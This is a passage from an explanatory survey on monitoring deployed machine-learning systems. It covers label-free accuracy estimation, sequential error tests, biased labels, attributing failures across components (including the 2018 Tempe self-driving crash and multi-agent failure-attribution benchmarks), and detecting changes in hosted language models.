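| Animals, new kinds within the same classes | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, and it works with black-box access if the component returns probabilities and the user has some labelled data. But all four methods did much worse on new kinds of animal. With an average gap of 11 points, the true accuracy could easily be 69% when the estimate is 80%.

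The result also depends on how the engineer measures confidence. The ATC column measures it by entropy, which uses every class's probability. On corrupted ImageNet images, using only the top probability would have cut ATC's average gap from 4.9 points to 2.5. An engineer without labels for the new data can't know which measure gives the better estimate.

### D3M

A monitor may not need to estimate accuracy if it can detect that accuracy has fallen. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to do this in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, using a method called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). Many different classifiers would fit the training data about equally well. If they disagree a lot on new inputs, the training data doesn't determine the answers for those inputs, and the deployed classifier may well be wrong.

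D3M has three stages:

1. **Training.** The developer gives the network a Bayesian last layer. For each image, this layer produces a bell curve for every logit instead of a single number. The component's answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibration.** The developer takes a batch of m familiar images that the network did not see in training, and needs no labels for them. The monitor draws 5,000 sets of random logits from the bell curves and uses each set to pick a label for every image. It records the largest share of labels, in any one set, that differ from the component's answers. The developer repeats this for 1,000 batches.
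3. **Deployment.** The monitor does the same calculation on a batch of m new images and raises an alarm if the result would be among the top 10% of the 1,000 recorded values.

In symbols, with ȳ_i for the component's answer on image i and ŷ_i⁽ᵏ⁾ for the label from random set k, the recorded value is

φ = max_k (1/m) Σ_i 1[ ŷ_i⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳ_i ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, with familiar batches of 50 images, φ reaches 18 disagreements out of 50 only one time in ten. A new batch with 25 disagreements then raises an alarm.

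D3M assumes that the right answer for a given input never changes. If radiologists change their diagnostic criteria, the images stay the same, so D3M raises no more alarms than usual, even if the model has become less accurate.

Under this assumption, Nguyen and colleagues show that if accuracy has fallen, some classifier that fits the old data must disagree with the deployed one more than before, provided the network could have learned the true rule. They also argue the converse, that a large enough rise in disagreement means accuracy has fallen, but their condition for this can never hold. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the component's error rate on old data and κ is an upper bound on how much the probability of any set of inputs has changed. Such a change can raise disagreement by at most κ. An alarm is therefore a reason to check for errors, but it doesn't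 prove that there are any.

They also prove that D3M can't reliably detect some failures. If the alternative classifiers disagree with the deployed one as much on familiar data as on new data, a real failure is hardly more likely to raise an alarm than an ordinary batch is. Collecting more images doesn't help, but training a more accurate component can.

### How often D3M is right

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes they knew reduced accuracy. For heart disease, they trained the network on data from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, then ran it on data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 small photographs that other researchers collected to match the older CIFAR-10 set as closely as possible. In Camelyon17, the network detects cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes, and the new images came from a different hospital. The table shows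 how often D3M raised an alarm.

| Images or patients per batch | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10.1, disagreement can reveal what ordinary tests for changed data miss. With batches of 50, a test that compares the distribution of the classifier's outputs raised an alarm 12% of the time, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. D3M raised an alarm 74% of the time. Detectron, an older disagreement method, did so 83% of the time, but it requires keeping the training data and retraining networks while the component is in use.

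The false-alarm rate on familiar data was below 10% in all these results because Nguyen and colleagues discarded every run in which it was higher and continued until they had ten they could keep. A developer could do the same, since the check needs only familiar data. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the actual changes, which a developer can't do before a change happens, so the detection rates are probably too high. Results also varied widely between runs when batches were small. For heart disease with batches of 20, the standard deviation was 28 percentage points, more than the average detection rate.

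The fourth test used records from seven hospitals to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. A network trained on older records did about as well on patients from 2018 to 2021, so any alarm was false, and D3M raised few. In another version, the network was trained on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then tested on growing numbers of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Its performance dropped, and D3M and the rival methods all detected the drop. Nguyen and colleagues plot the alarm rates for both versions but don't give the exact numbers.

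D3M needs the Bayesian last layer, so an outsider with black-box access can't use it. Someone who could read the network's features could train such a layer on top of them, as the researchers did for Camelyon17, but a hospital that bought its classifier usually lacks that access. D3M doesn't need the training data after calibration, which helps the developer, especially if that data consists of patient records.

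A related signal is a change in how much each input feature, such as age or blood pressure, contributes to the component's predictions. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, calls this explanation shift and reports that tracking it is more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than comparing the inputs or the predictions themselves. Tracking explanation shift also cannot detect a change in the correct answers alone.

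### When some answers arrive

True labels remove the need to guess what kind of change has occurred. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas use them to test whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance that the user chooses. The test compares two cautious estimates. U is an upper limit for the error rate on old data, and L_t is a lower limit for the error rate since deployment, after t labelled cases. The monitor raises an alarm when

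L_t > U + tolerance

Suppose hospital B has 2,000 labelled X-rays and its classifier is wrong on 10% of them. With a 5% chance of being too low, a standard formula gives

U = 0.10 + √( ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 2,000) ) ≈ 0.127

If the hospital tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off when L_t exceeds 17.7%. As with the betting tests, the hospital can check L_t after each new label without causing extra false alarms. The method works with any black-box component and any kind of change.

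If the error rate can vary over time, however, the test checks the average rate since deployment, which responds slowly to a recent change. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of its first 10,000 cases and on 25% after that. The average takes another 5,000 cases to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case, so that a long good period can't hide a recent failure.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error rate instead, with a betting test. Let z be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let the limit be 15%. Each labelled case multiplies the gambler's wealth by

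b = 1 + λ(z − 0.15)

where λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1, a wrong answer multiplies wealth by 1.85 and a right one by 0.85. As long as the error rate stays at or below 15%, the gambler can't expect to profit. If it rises to 25%, a gambler who knew the best bet would typically reach a wealth of 100 after about 136 labelled cases. If it rises only to 18%, that takes about 1,370. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that the expected delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

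Timans and colleagues run many such tests side by side, one for each setting a user might choose. For example, the hospital could let the classifier decide alone only when its confidence exceeds some threshold, and assign a gambler to each possible threshold. The hospital then rules out any threshold whose gambler gets rich. If none is left, the component probably needs retraining. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a hospital that keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks best.

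Their test needs a label after each decision. Late labels still provide valid evidence, but only about past decisions. A hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a month and waits 30 days for each diagnosis will have used a failing classifier on about 1,000 more patients by the time the label that reveals the failure arrives.

### Sending a sample for labelling

The hospital can get answers sooner by sending a random sample of X-rays to a radiologist. If it labels one image in 16, it needs about 2,200 images to collect 136 labels, or a little over two months. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, try to reduce this delay by having another model label the rest. Its labels may be wrong, so they use the radiologist's labels to correct for its average mistake:

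estimated error = apparent error on unlabelled cases + (true error − apparent error) on labelled cases

"Apparent" means judged by the other model's labels. Suppose the classifier's apparent error rate is 12% on the unlabelled X-rays. On the X-rays the radiologist has labelled, its error rate is 15% by the radiologist's labels and 11% by the other model's. The estimated error rate is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%.

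The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the other model is very inaccurate. Accurate labels from that model make the estimate less noisy, but poor ones can make it noisier, so the method sets the labels' weight based on recent cases.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 when it used only the true labels. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm. In a test with a language model that answered questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used only the true labels. The average alarm in this test came at step 509 when the other model was the weakest they tried, and at step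 450 when it was the strongest.

These gains are useful but modest, and they were measured under default settings that allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A hospital that wanted a stricter limit would wait longer for an alarm with either method.

### Which cases get labels

All these tests assume that the labelled cases are a fair sample. Suppose the classifier reports pneumonia on 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and doctors order a laboratory test only for those 100 patients. The laboratory tests confirm pneumonia in 80 of them and rule it out in 20. If the classifier missed 10 cases among the other 900 patients, its error rate is 3%. If it missed 50, its error rate is 7%. The hospital's labels are the same either way, so the hospital can't tell which error rate is correct even though it has plenty of labels.

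Fraud detection has a similar bias. Solozobov points out that the labels that arrive early may not be typical, because some fraud is easy to notice and report while other fraud goes undetected. Suppose a bank finds that customers usually report 40% of fraud within a week. If it has 20 reports after a week, it might estimate a total of 50 cases. This works only if customers keep reporting at the same speed and the fraud they notice quickly resembles the rest.

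The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged cases and count each one for several. If the hospital tests 90 of the 900 unflagged patients and finds 3 missed cases, each counts for 10, so the estimate is 30 missed cases. Adding the 20 false reports gives 50 errors, a rate of 5%. The estimate is rough, because another random 90 might easily have included one missed case or six.

Treating patients after a warning biases the measured accuracy in a way that random sampling can't correct. Suppose a component warns that 100 patients will develop sepsis, and 60 of them would have done so without treatment. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 30 of these cases. The records then show 30 correct warnings instead of 60, so the component looks half as accurate as it was. Timans and colleagues cite an argument that an effective model ought to change what happens in the world, so the data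 will shift when it works.

### Whether indirect evidence is enough

Solozobov tested whether indirect signs, or proxies, can support an organisation's decisions while it waits months for correct answers. The data covered 590,540 online card transactions over six months, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days, then compared each later 30-day period with the first using three proxies: the distribution of the classifier's scores, the distribution of the transactions' features, and the classifier's uncertainty.

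Solozobov combined the proxies with the age and completeness of the available labels into one "sufficiency" score between 0 and 1. A change counted as detected if it pushed this score at least 0.05 below its value for the same period without the change. Solozobov introduced the changes artificially:

| Change | Periods in which the proxies detected it |
|---|---|
| Noise in three features, correct answers unchanged | 5 of 5 |
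| Noise in features and changed answers | 5 of 5 |
| Changed answers only | 0 of 5 |

The last row follows from the experiment's design. Solozobov relabelled fraudulent transactions as legitimate but did not change the features, so the proxies received the same data. In the final period, the score was 0.294 with or without the change, but it would have been 0.008 with the true labels.

The first row is less encouraging than it looks. In the first period with noisy features, the proxies detected the change even though the classifier performed as well as it did without the noise. The comparison also requires data from the same period without the change, which no real organisation has. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the proxies would raise false alarms in use.

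Even when Solozobov changed nothing, the score fell below 0.5, the level he treats as insufficient, in the fourth period, mostly because the labels had aged. He chose the weights and decay rate that determine this timing, so it is not a general deadline for getting new labels. But the last row of the table would be the same with any weights. Solozobov concludes that organisations have to keep checking against true answers, at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence they can tolerate.

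## When a system has several learned parts, which one failed?

An organisation that has the correct answer for every case may still learn only that its system failed, not which component to repair. Suppose hospital B buys a second component that finds the lungs in each X-ray and crops the image before passing it to the classifier. If the supplier updates the cropper to leave narrower margins, every image the classifier receives changes, even though the patients and the scanner are the same. This is covariate shift for the classifier, caused by another component of the same system.

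An end-to-end test checks only the final output, so, as with the workplace support chatbot, it can show that errors have risen but not which component is responsible. Testing the components separately can miss the problem. The cropper passes because the lungs are still inside the picture, and the classifier passes because the engineer tests it on stored images with the old margins. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, conclude that engineers need to test each component inside the whole system, on the inputs it actually receives from other components.

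### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

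The driving system's perception software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Prediction software then forecast the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. Planning software steered or braked if the forecast path crossed the car's own.

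Much of the trouble lay in how perception and prediction fitted together. Whenever an object's class changed, the prediction software ignored its earlier positions, as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains. The woman's class changed again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
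| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the woman's classification changed, the software had no history from which to work out her movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When her classification stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane. By the time she reached the car's lane, the sensors had been detecting her for four seconds, but the software had never predicted that she would walk across the road.

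Even if Uber's software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because the engineers had not programmed it to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted the crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash. It instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

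The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Apart from the wrong labels, the software worked as its engineers had designed it. A separate test of the prediction software, with steady labels and complete histories, would probably have missed the problem.

Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed how the system handled tracking histories, pedestrians' goals and emergency braking, so the simulation shows that the new version would have worked, but not which change mattered. Volvo also simulated the car's standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations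 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not any of this software. It found that she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It listed three contributing failures at Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

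Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. The component logs show why the car didn't brake in time, but investigators needed interviews, phone records and company documents to learn why nothing else prevented the crash.

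### Checking a component without correct answers

The investigators in Tempe knew which label was right. In everyday use, nobody labels every intermediate output. Engineers can instead use a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a component's output should respond to a known change in its input. If x is the original input and x̃ the changed one, the relation is a test that a correct component f should pass:

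M(x, x̃, f(x), f(x̃)) = true

Chowdhury and D'Souza give several examples:

- An image classifier should return the same label after someone adds slight noise to the picture.
- An object detector may lose some objects in artificial fog, but it should not report new ones.
- A program that reads text from photographs should return nearly the same text from a slightly corrupted photograph. They allow a difference of two characters.

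A similar rule could have helped in Tempe. The label on an object that the sensors have followed for two seconds should not change from "vehicle" to "bicycle".

A component can pass such tests and still be wrong. For example, a classifier that calls every X-ray normal will give the same label whatever noise the engineer adds. The tests can also be unfair if the change is too strong, since fog may make a sign impossible for anyone to read.

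### SETA

SETA, short for State-based Execution Trace Analysis, uses metamorphic relations to compare components within a system. It works like this:

1. Run the system on an image. Log which components ran, with each one's input and output.
2. Alter the image, for instance by adding fog, and run the system again with the same logging.
3. Check each component's relations. Component i gets a score S_i of 1 if they all hold and 0 if any is broken.
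4. Count the pair of runs as a failure if any component scored 0.
5. Repeat this for many images and alterations, then calculate each component's failure contribution:

FC_i = (failed pairs in which S_i = 0) / (all failed pairs)

A component's attribution score is its failure contribution divided by the total for all components, α_i = FC_i / Σ_j FC_j. Suppose one component detects speed signs and a second reads them. In 100 failed pairs, the detector breaks a rule in 80 and the reader in 40, including 20 in which both do. Their failure contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, so their attribution scores are 0.67 and 0.33. A "failure" here means a broken rule somewhere in the system, whether or not the final answer is wrong.

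Chowdhury and D'Souza applied SETA to a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. A small detector finds objects along the track and passes some of them to one of five classifiers, for example to read a speed limit. No suitable labelled test set existed, so they corrupted ordinary railway images. These are some of the attribution scores they report, with totals added:

| Corruption | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Total |
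|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Frost | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

The detector has the highest score for all ten listed corruptions, which suggests repairing it first. However, by SETA's formula each row of scores should add up to 1, and none does. The scores therefore can't be the shares of blame that the formula defines, and at best they rank the parts.

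Even the ranking is doubtful, because the detector had to meet stricter rules. Each box it drew had to overlap the original by more than 0.9, among other conditions, while a classifier only had to keep its label. The other three classifiers never ran during the experiment, so their scores of zero are not evidence that they performed well.

The detector can also miss objects without breaking the rules. A detector that finds nothing in a noisy image passes every rule, which may be why the scores for impulse noise are so low. The published algorithm can also count the detector's mistake against another component. When a pair of images fails, the algorithm adds a point against any classifier that ran on the original image but not on the altered one. If the detector misses a speed sign in the altered image, the classifier never runs, so the point counts against the classifier.

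As a check, Chowdhury and D'Souza used SETA to estimate the accuracy of three independent classifiers on small photographs. The estimates were between 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points too high. A custom-built network had the lowest estimate, but the actual accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, was slightly lower, at 79.8% against 80.0%.

### From correlation to cause

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that SETA's scores are correlational, not causal. In the example with 100 failed pairs, the detector and the sign reader both broke a rule 20 times. The detector may have given the reader a badly cropped sign, or the fog may have confused both components independently. To find out, an engineer can crop the foggy image where the detector found the sign in the clear image, then give that crop to the reader. If the reader now gets the sign right, the bad crop was responsible.

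Replacing one component's output and rerunning the rest gives stronger evidence than counting failures that coincide, but it doesn't always produce a unique division of blame. For example, a bank may use one model to predict the share of borrowers who will default and another to predict the share of each defaulted loan it will lose, then multiply the two to forecast its losses. Suppose the forecast is 2% × 40% = 0.8% and the true result is 3% × 60% = 1.8%, a gap of 1 percentage point.

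If the bank corrects the default rate first, the forecast rises to 3% × 40% = 1.2%. The default model then accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the gap and the loss model for 0.6. Correcting the loss rate first reverses the two figures. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, show that the results of the standard step-by-step method generally depend on the order of correction. One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages each model's contribution over every possible order and here gives each model 0.5 points. This removes the dependence on order, but averaging is still a convention for dividing an effect that the two errors produced together.

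### Failures that pass every health check

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incident reports from systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept running and passed its health checks while producing wrong output. These silent failures took a mean of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

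In one case, a company's software answered questions by searching a collection of documents. An embedding model turned each document and each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the software retrieved the documents whose numbers were most similar to the question's. Then a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a different embedding model, while questions still went through the old one. The two sets of numbers were no longer comparable, and average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41.

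The retriever always returned a fixed number of documents, however badly they matched, so nothing crashed. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant material for nine days, until a user's complaint led to an investigation.

A check at the boundary between the two components could have raised an alarm much sooner. Paul and Nandy built a test system with six components, including a retriever and a language model, and introduced 23 kinds of fault, running each 100 times. One check measured the average similarity of the retrieved documents and required it to exceed 0.62. This check and another, which tested whether the final answer agreed with those documents, together caught 73% of silent failures. The checks added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request.

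Systems with three or more protective measures, such as these checks and separate resource limits for each component, recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. This comparison overstates the benefit of the measures because the baseline lacked even the common practice of retrying failed requests after increasing delays. The experiments also used only one small system, not a live service.

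The incident figures have limits too. The company reports came from a small number of organisations, and many of the open-source ones concerned two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. An incident qualified only if it had a documented root cause and had either affected users or triggered a call to an engineer. This excludes silent failures that nobody noticed, so the true share of silent failures could be higher and the true delay longer.

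Paul and Nandy describe a fault in which a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 and failed a test for exact equality. The standard 64-bit floating-point format stores both values as the same number, so the fault can't have happened quite as they describe it.

### Naming the agent and the step

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles exchange messages, and a failed run may leave a log of dozens of steps. Failure attribution means finding the agent and step that caused the failure. Researchers usually use another language model, called a judge, to identify both from the log.

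Judges did badly on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. The best method for naming the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step where it went wrong was right 14.2% of the time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, argue that the task was hard partly because the logs recorded what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it had received. They judged that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, even a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log.

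They collected 220 failed runs from three systems with fuller records, then removed some of the information to measure its value:

| Information available to the judge | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Inputs and outputs | 57% | 23% |
| Inputs, outputs and system configuration | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, and the ability to re-run the system | 67% | 33% |

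These judges also had the correct answer to the original task. Without it, their accuracy with the full record dropped to 59% for components and 26% for steps. Fuller logs help, but the judge still names the wrong step in about two thirds of runs.

People don't fully agree on the right step either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the annotators for this benchmark scored 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps before they discussed the difficult cases. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts from the view that a failure can have several plausible causes, so a benchmark that accepts only one may mark a reasonable answer as wrong.

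The answer can also depend on how the failing step is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4, and a fact-checking agent lets it through at step 6. Who&When defines the failing step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success, which is step 4. Chen and colleagues choose step 6, because until then the system could still have recovered. A developer might want to repair both agents, but a customer deciding which supplier to pursue would get a different answer from each definition.

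Judges do somewhat better when they examine how each agent uses what it receives. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. BLADE estimates which earlier steps each step relies on, then checks whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Across five sets of runs, 1,228 in total, it identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same judge reading the whole log at once.

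### Injected errors and real ones

Because labelling real failures is slow and uncertain, researchers also create failures on purpose. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run up to some step, inserts an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the cause is known. The method produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks.

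Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted errors can be too easy to recognise. They tested three general-purpose judges, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, on 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, and the judges found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of runs. A simple classifier that counted words in one step at a time found it in all 311. It also found 95% of faulty steps in 3,276 runs of another system. The classifier never compared one step with another, so it can't have worked out what went wrong in the run.

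The text-game runs had an even simpler clue to the error's location, because inserting the error had stopped the log from recording the agent's reasoning. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained judges on these labels, and the judges scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9.

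Results on a third benchmark, AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural failures, suggest that performance on inserted errors can be misleading. A word-counting classifier found 66% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The comparison is rough because the test included only 55 natural failures and the two kinds came from different mixes of tasks.

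Training on artificial failures can still be useful. *AgenTracer* (2026) trained a small model on runs with inserted errors and runs that researchers had replayed with corrections. The model outperformed much larger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro by up to 18% on Who&When, whose failures occurred naturally. A developer considering a judge should therefore look for its accuracy on natural failures, preferably from a similar system.

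Even an accurate judge can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run if it only reads the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose a stricter standard, which requires the investigator to restore the system to the moment before the suspected cause, change only that cause, and let the run continue. If the agent had read a false statement, for example, the investigator would correct it and see whether the agent then succeeded.

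### What to log at each boundary

Investigators can run such tests only if someone has kept the right records. Chen and colleagues, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, and Chowdhury and D'Souza all record similar things. Combined with what the cases above required, their lists suggest logging the following whenever one component passes data to another:

- **The full input and output**, with the time, the step number and the component's name. For a language model, the input includes its instructions and everything it retrieved.
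- **Versions and settings** of every model, prompt, tool and threshold. In the case of the swapped embedding model, comparing two version numbers would have revealed the mismatch.
- **Routing**, meaning which components ran, which tools they called, and what came back, including errors.
- **Quality measures**, such as confidence or the similarity of retrieved documents, with an alarm if they leave their usual range.
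- **Stored information and when the component discards it.** In Tempe, the discarded tracking histories were essential to explaining the crash.
- **The state needed to run the case again**, including files, databases and random numbers.

With these records, an engineer can apply the tests for changed data at every boundary. If hospital B's scanner images look the same as last month but the cropper's outputs have changed, the change began in the cropper. The new margins might be sensible, so the cropper may not be at fault, but the engineer now knows which two components to test together.

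A snapshot of a simulation can easily omit the state of the random number generator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed set of rules instead of a language model. Their snapshots initially left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Across 24 starting points, 9 restored runs differed from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time. Five copies restored from the same snapshot all agreed, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. Once they saved and restored the position as well, every run matched the original.

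A run may be impossible to repeat exactly if it uses a language model that another company hosts, because the same request can produce different answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp then recommend repeating both the original and the altered run many times and comparing how often each fails. They also advise first checking that unaltered replays fail about as often as the live system does.

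## What counts as unfamiliar for a language model, and how is it monitored?

Suppose hospital B adds a language model that rewrites radiologists' reports as letters for patients. Another company runs the model on its own computers, and the hospital sends it each report over the internet. The definitions of unfamiliar data that worked for the X-ray classifier are hard to apply to this model.

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text and usually don't disclose what is in them, so the hospital can't compare a report with the training data to check whether it is out-of-distribution. Even if it could, almost any report would resemble something in the data. Model scope is no easier to use, because it depends on each input having one correct output, and two letters written from the same input can differ in nearly every sentence and both be accurate.

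The same report can also produce a different letter each time. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software picks each token at random according to the softmax probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how varied the text is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that even the logits fluctuate between identical requests, because they depend slightly on which other requests the computer processes at the same time and which chips it uses. So a letter that differs from yesterday's is little evidence that the model has changed.

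But the model itself may have changed. The X-ray classifier stays the same until the hospital replaces it, whereas a hosting company can alter a language model without telling its customers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways: the company might train the model further (fine-tuning), store its weights less precisely to save money (quantization), substitute a smaller model trained to imitate the original (distillation), or edit the standing instructions that accompany every request.

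### Comparing with what the hospital validated

In place of the training data, the hospital can use the evidence on which it approved the application. Suppose that before launch it ran 300 typical reports through the model several times each, and radiologists checked the resulting letters. The hospital kept the reports, the letters, the radiologists' verdicts and the model's version and settings. These records describe the model's reference behaviour.

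"Unfamiliar" can then mean a report unlike those 300, or letters unlike those the model wrote for them. A report on a brain scan would be unfamiliar if all 300 concerned chests. The model may well have been trained on millions of pages about brain scans, but nobody at the hospital has checked how it handles brain scan reports.

To compare new reports with old ones, the hospital can run both through an embedding model. The tests for changed data then work as they do on image features. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), for example, can compare this month's embeddings with those of the 300 reports. The hospital can also sort reports by topic and compare how common each topic is. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), commercial monitoring tools mostly use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous measurements and the Population Stability Index (PSI) for categories:

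PSI = Σ_c (new_c − old_c) × ln(new_c / old_c)

Here old_c and new_c are the shares of category c, and the index is 0 if no share has changed. If chest reports fall from 80% to 60% and all others rise from 20% to 40%, the index is 0.058 + 0.139, or about 0.20. The formula fails for a topic absent from the reference because it would divide by zero, so a new topic needs a separate alarm.

Distances between embeddings can mostly reflect subject matter, so they may barely change if reports start arriving without their final paragraph, even though that could ruin the letters. The hospital also has to keep using the same embedding model, because switching would make every report appear to have changed.

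### Rerunning a fixed test

The hospital can rerun its 300 reports on a schedule to check whether the model has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this kind of comparison well known by testing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same tasks. It showed how much a model's behavior could change in three months. The change was not hidden, since OpenAI offered both versions under separate names.

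One task in the study was to say whether a number is prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on the 500 numbers used in the study's first version. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Even when the March version listed the divisors to check, it often didn't do the divisions. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the study didn't show a loss of ability.

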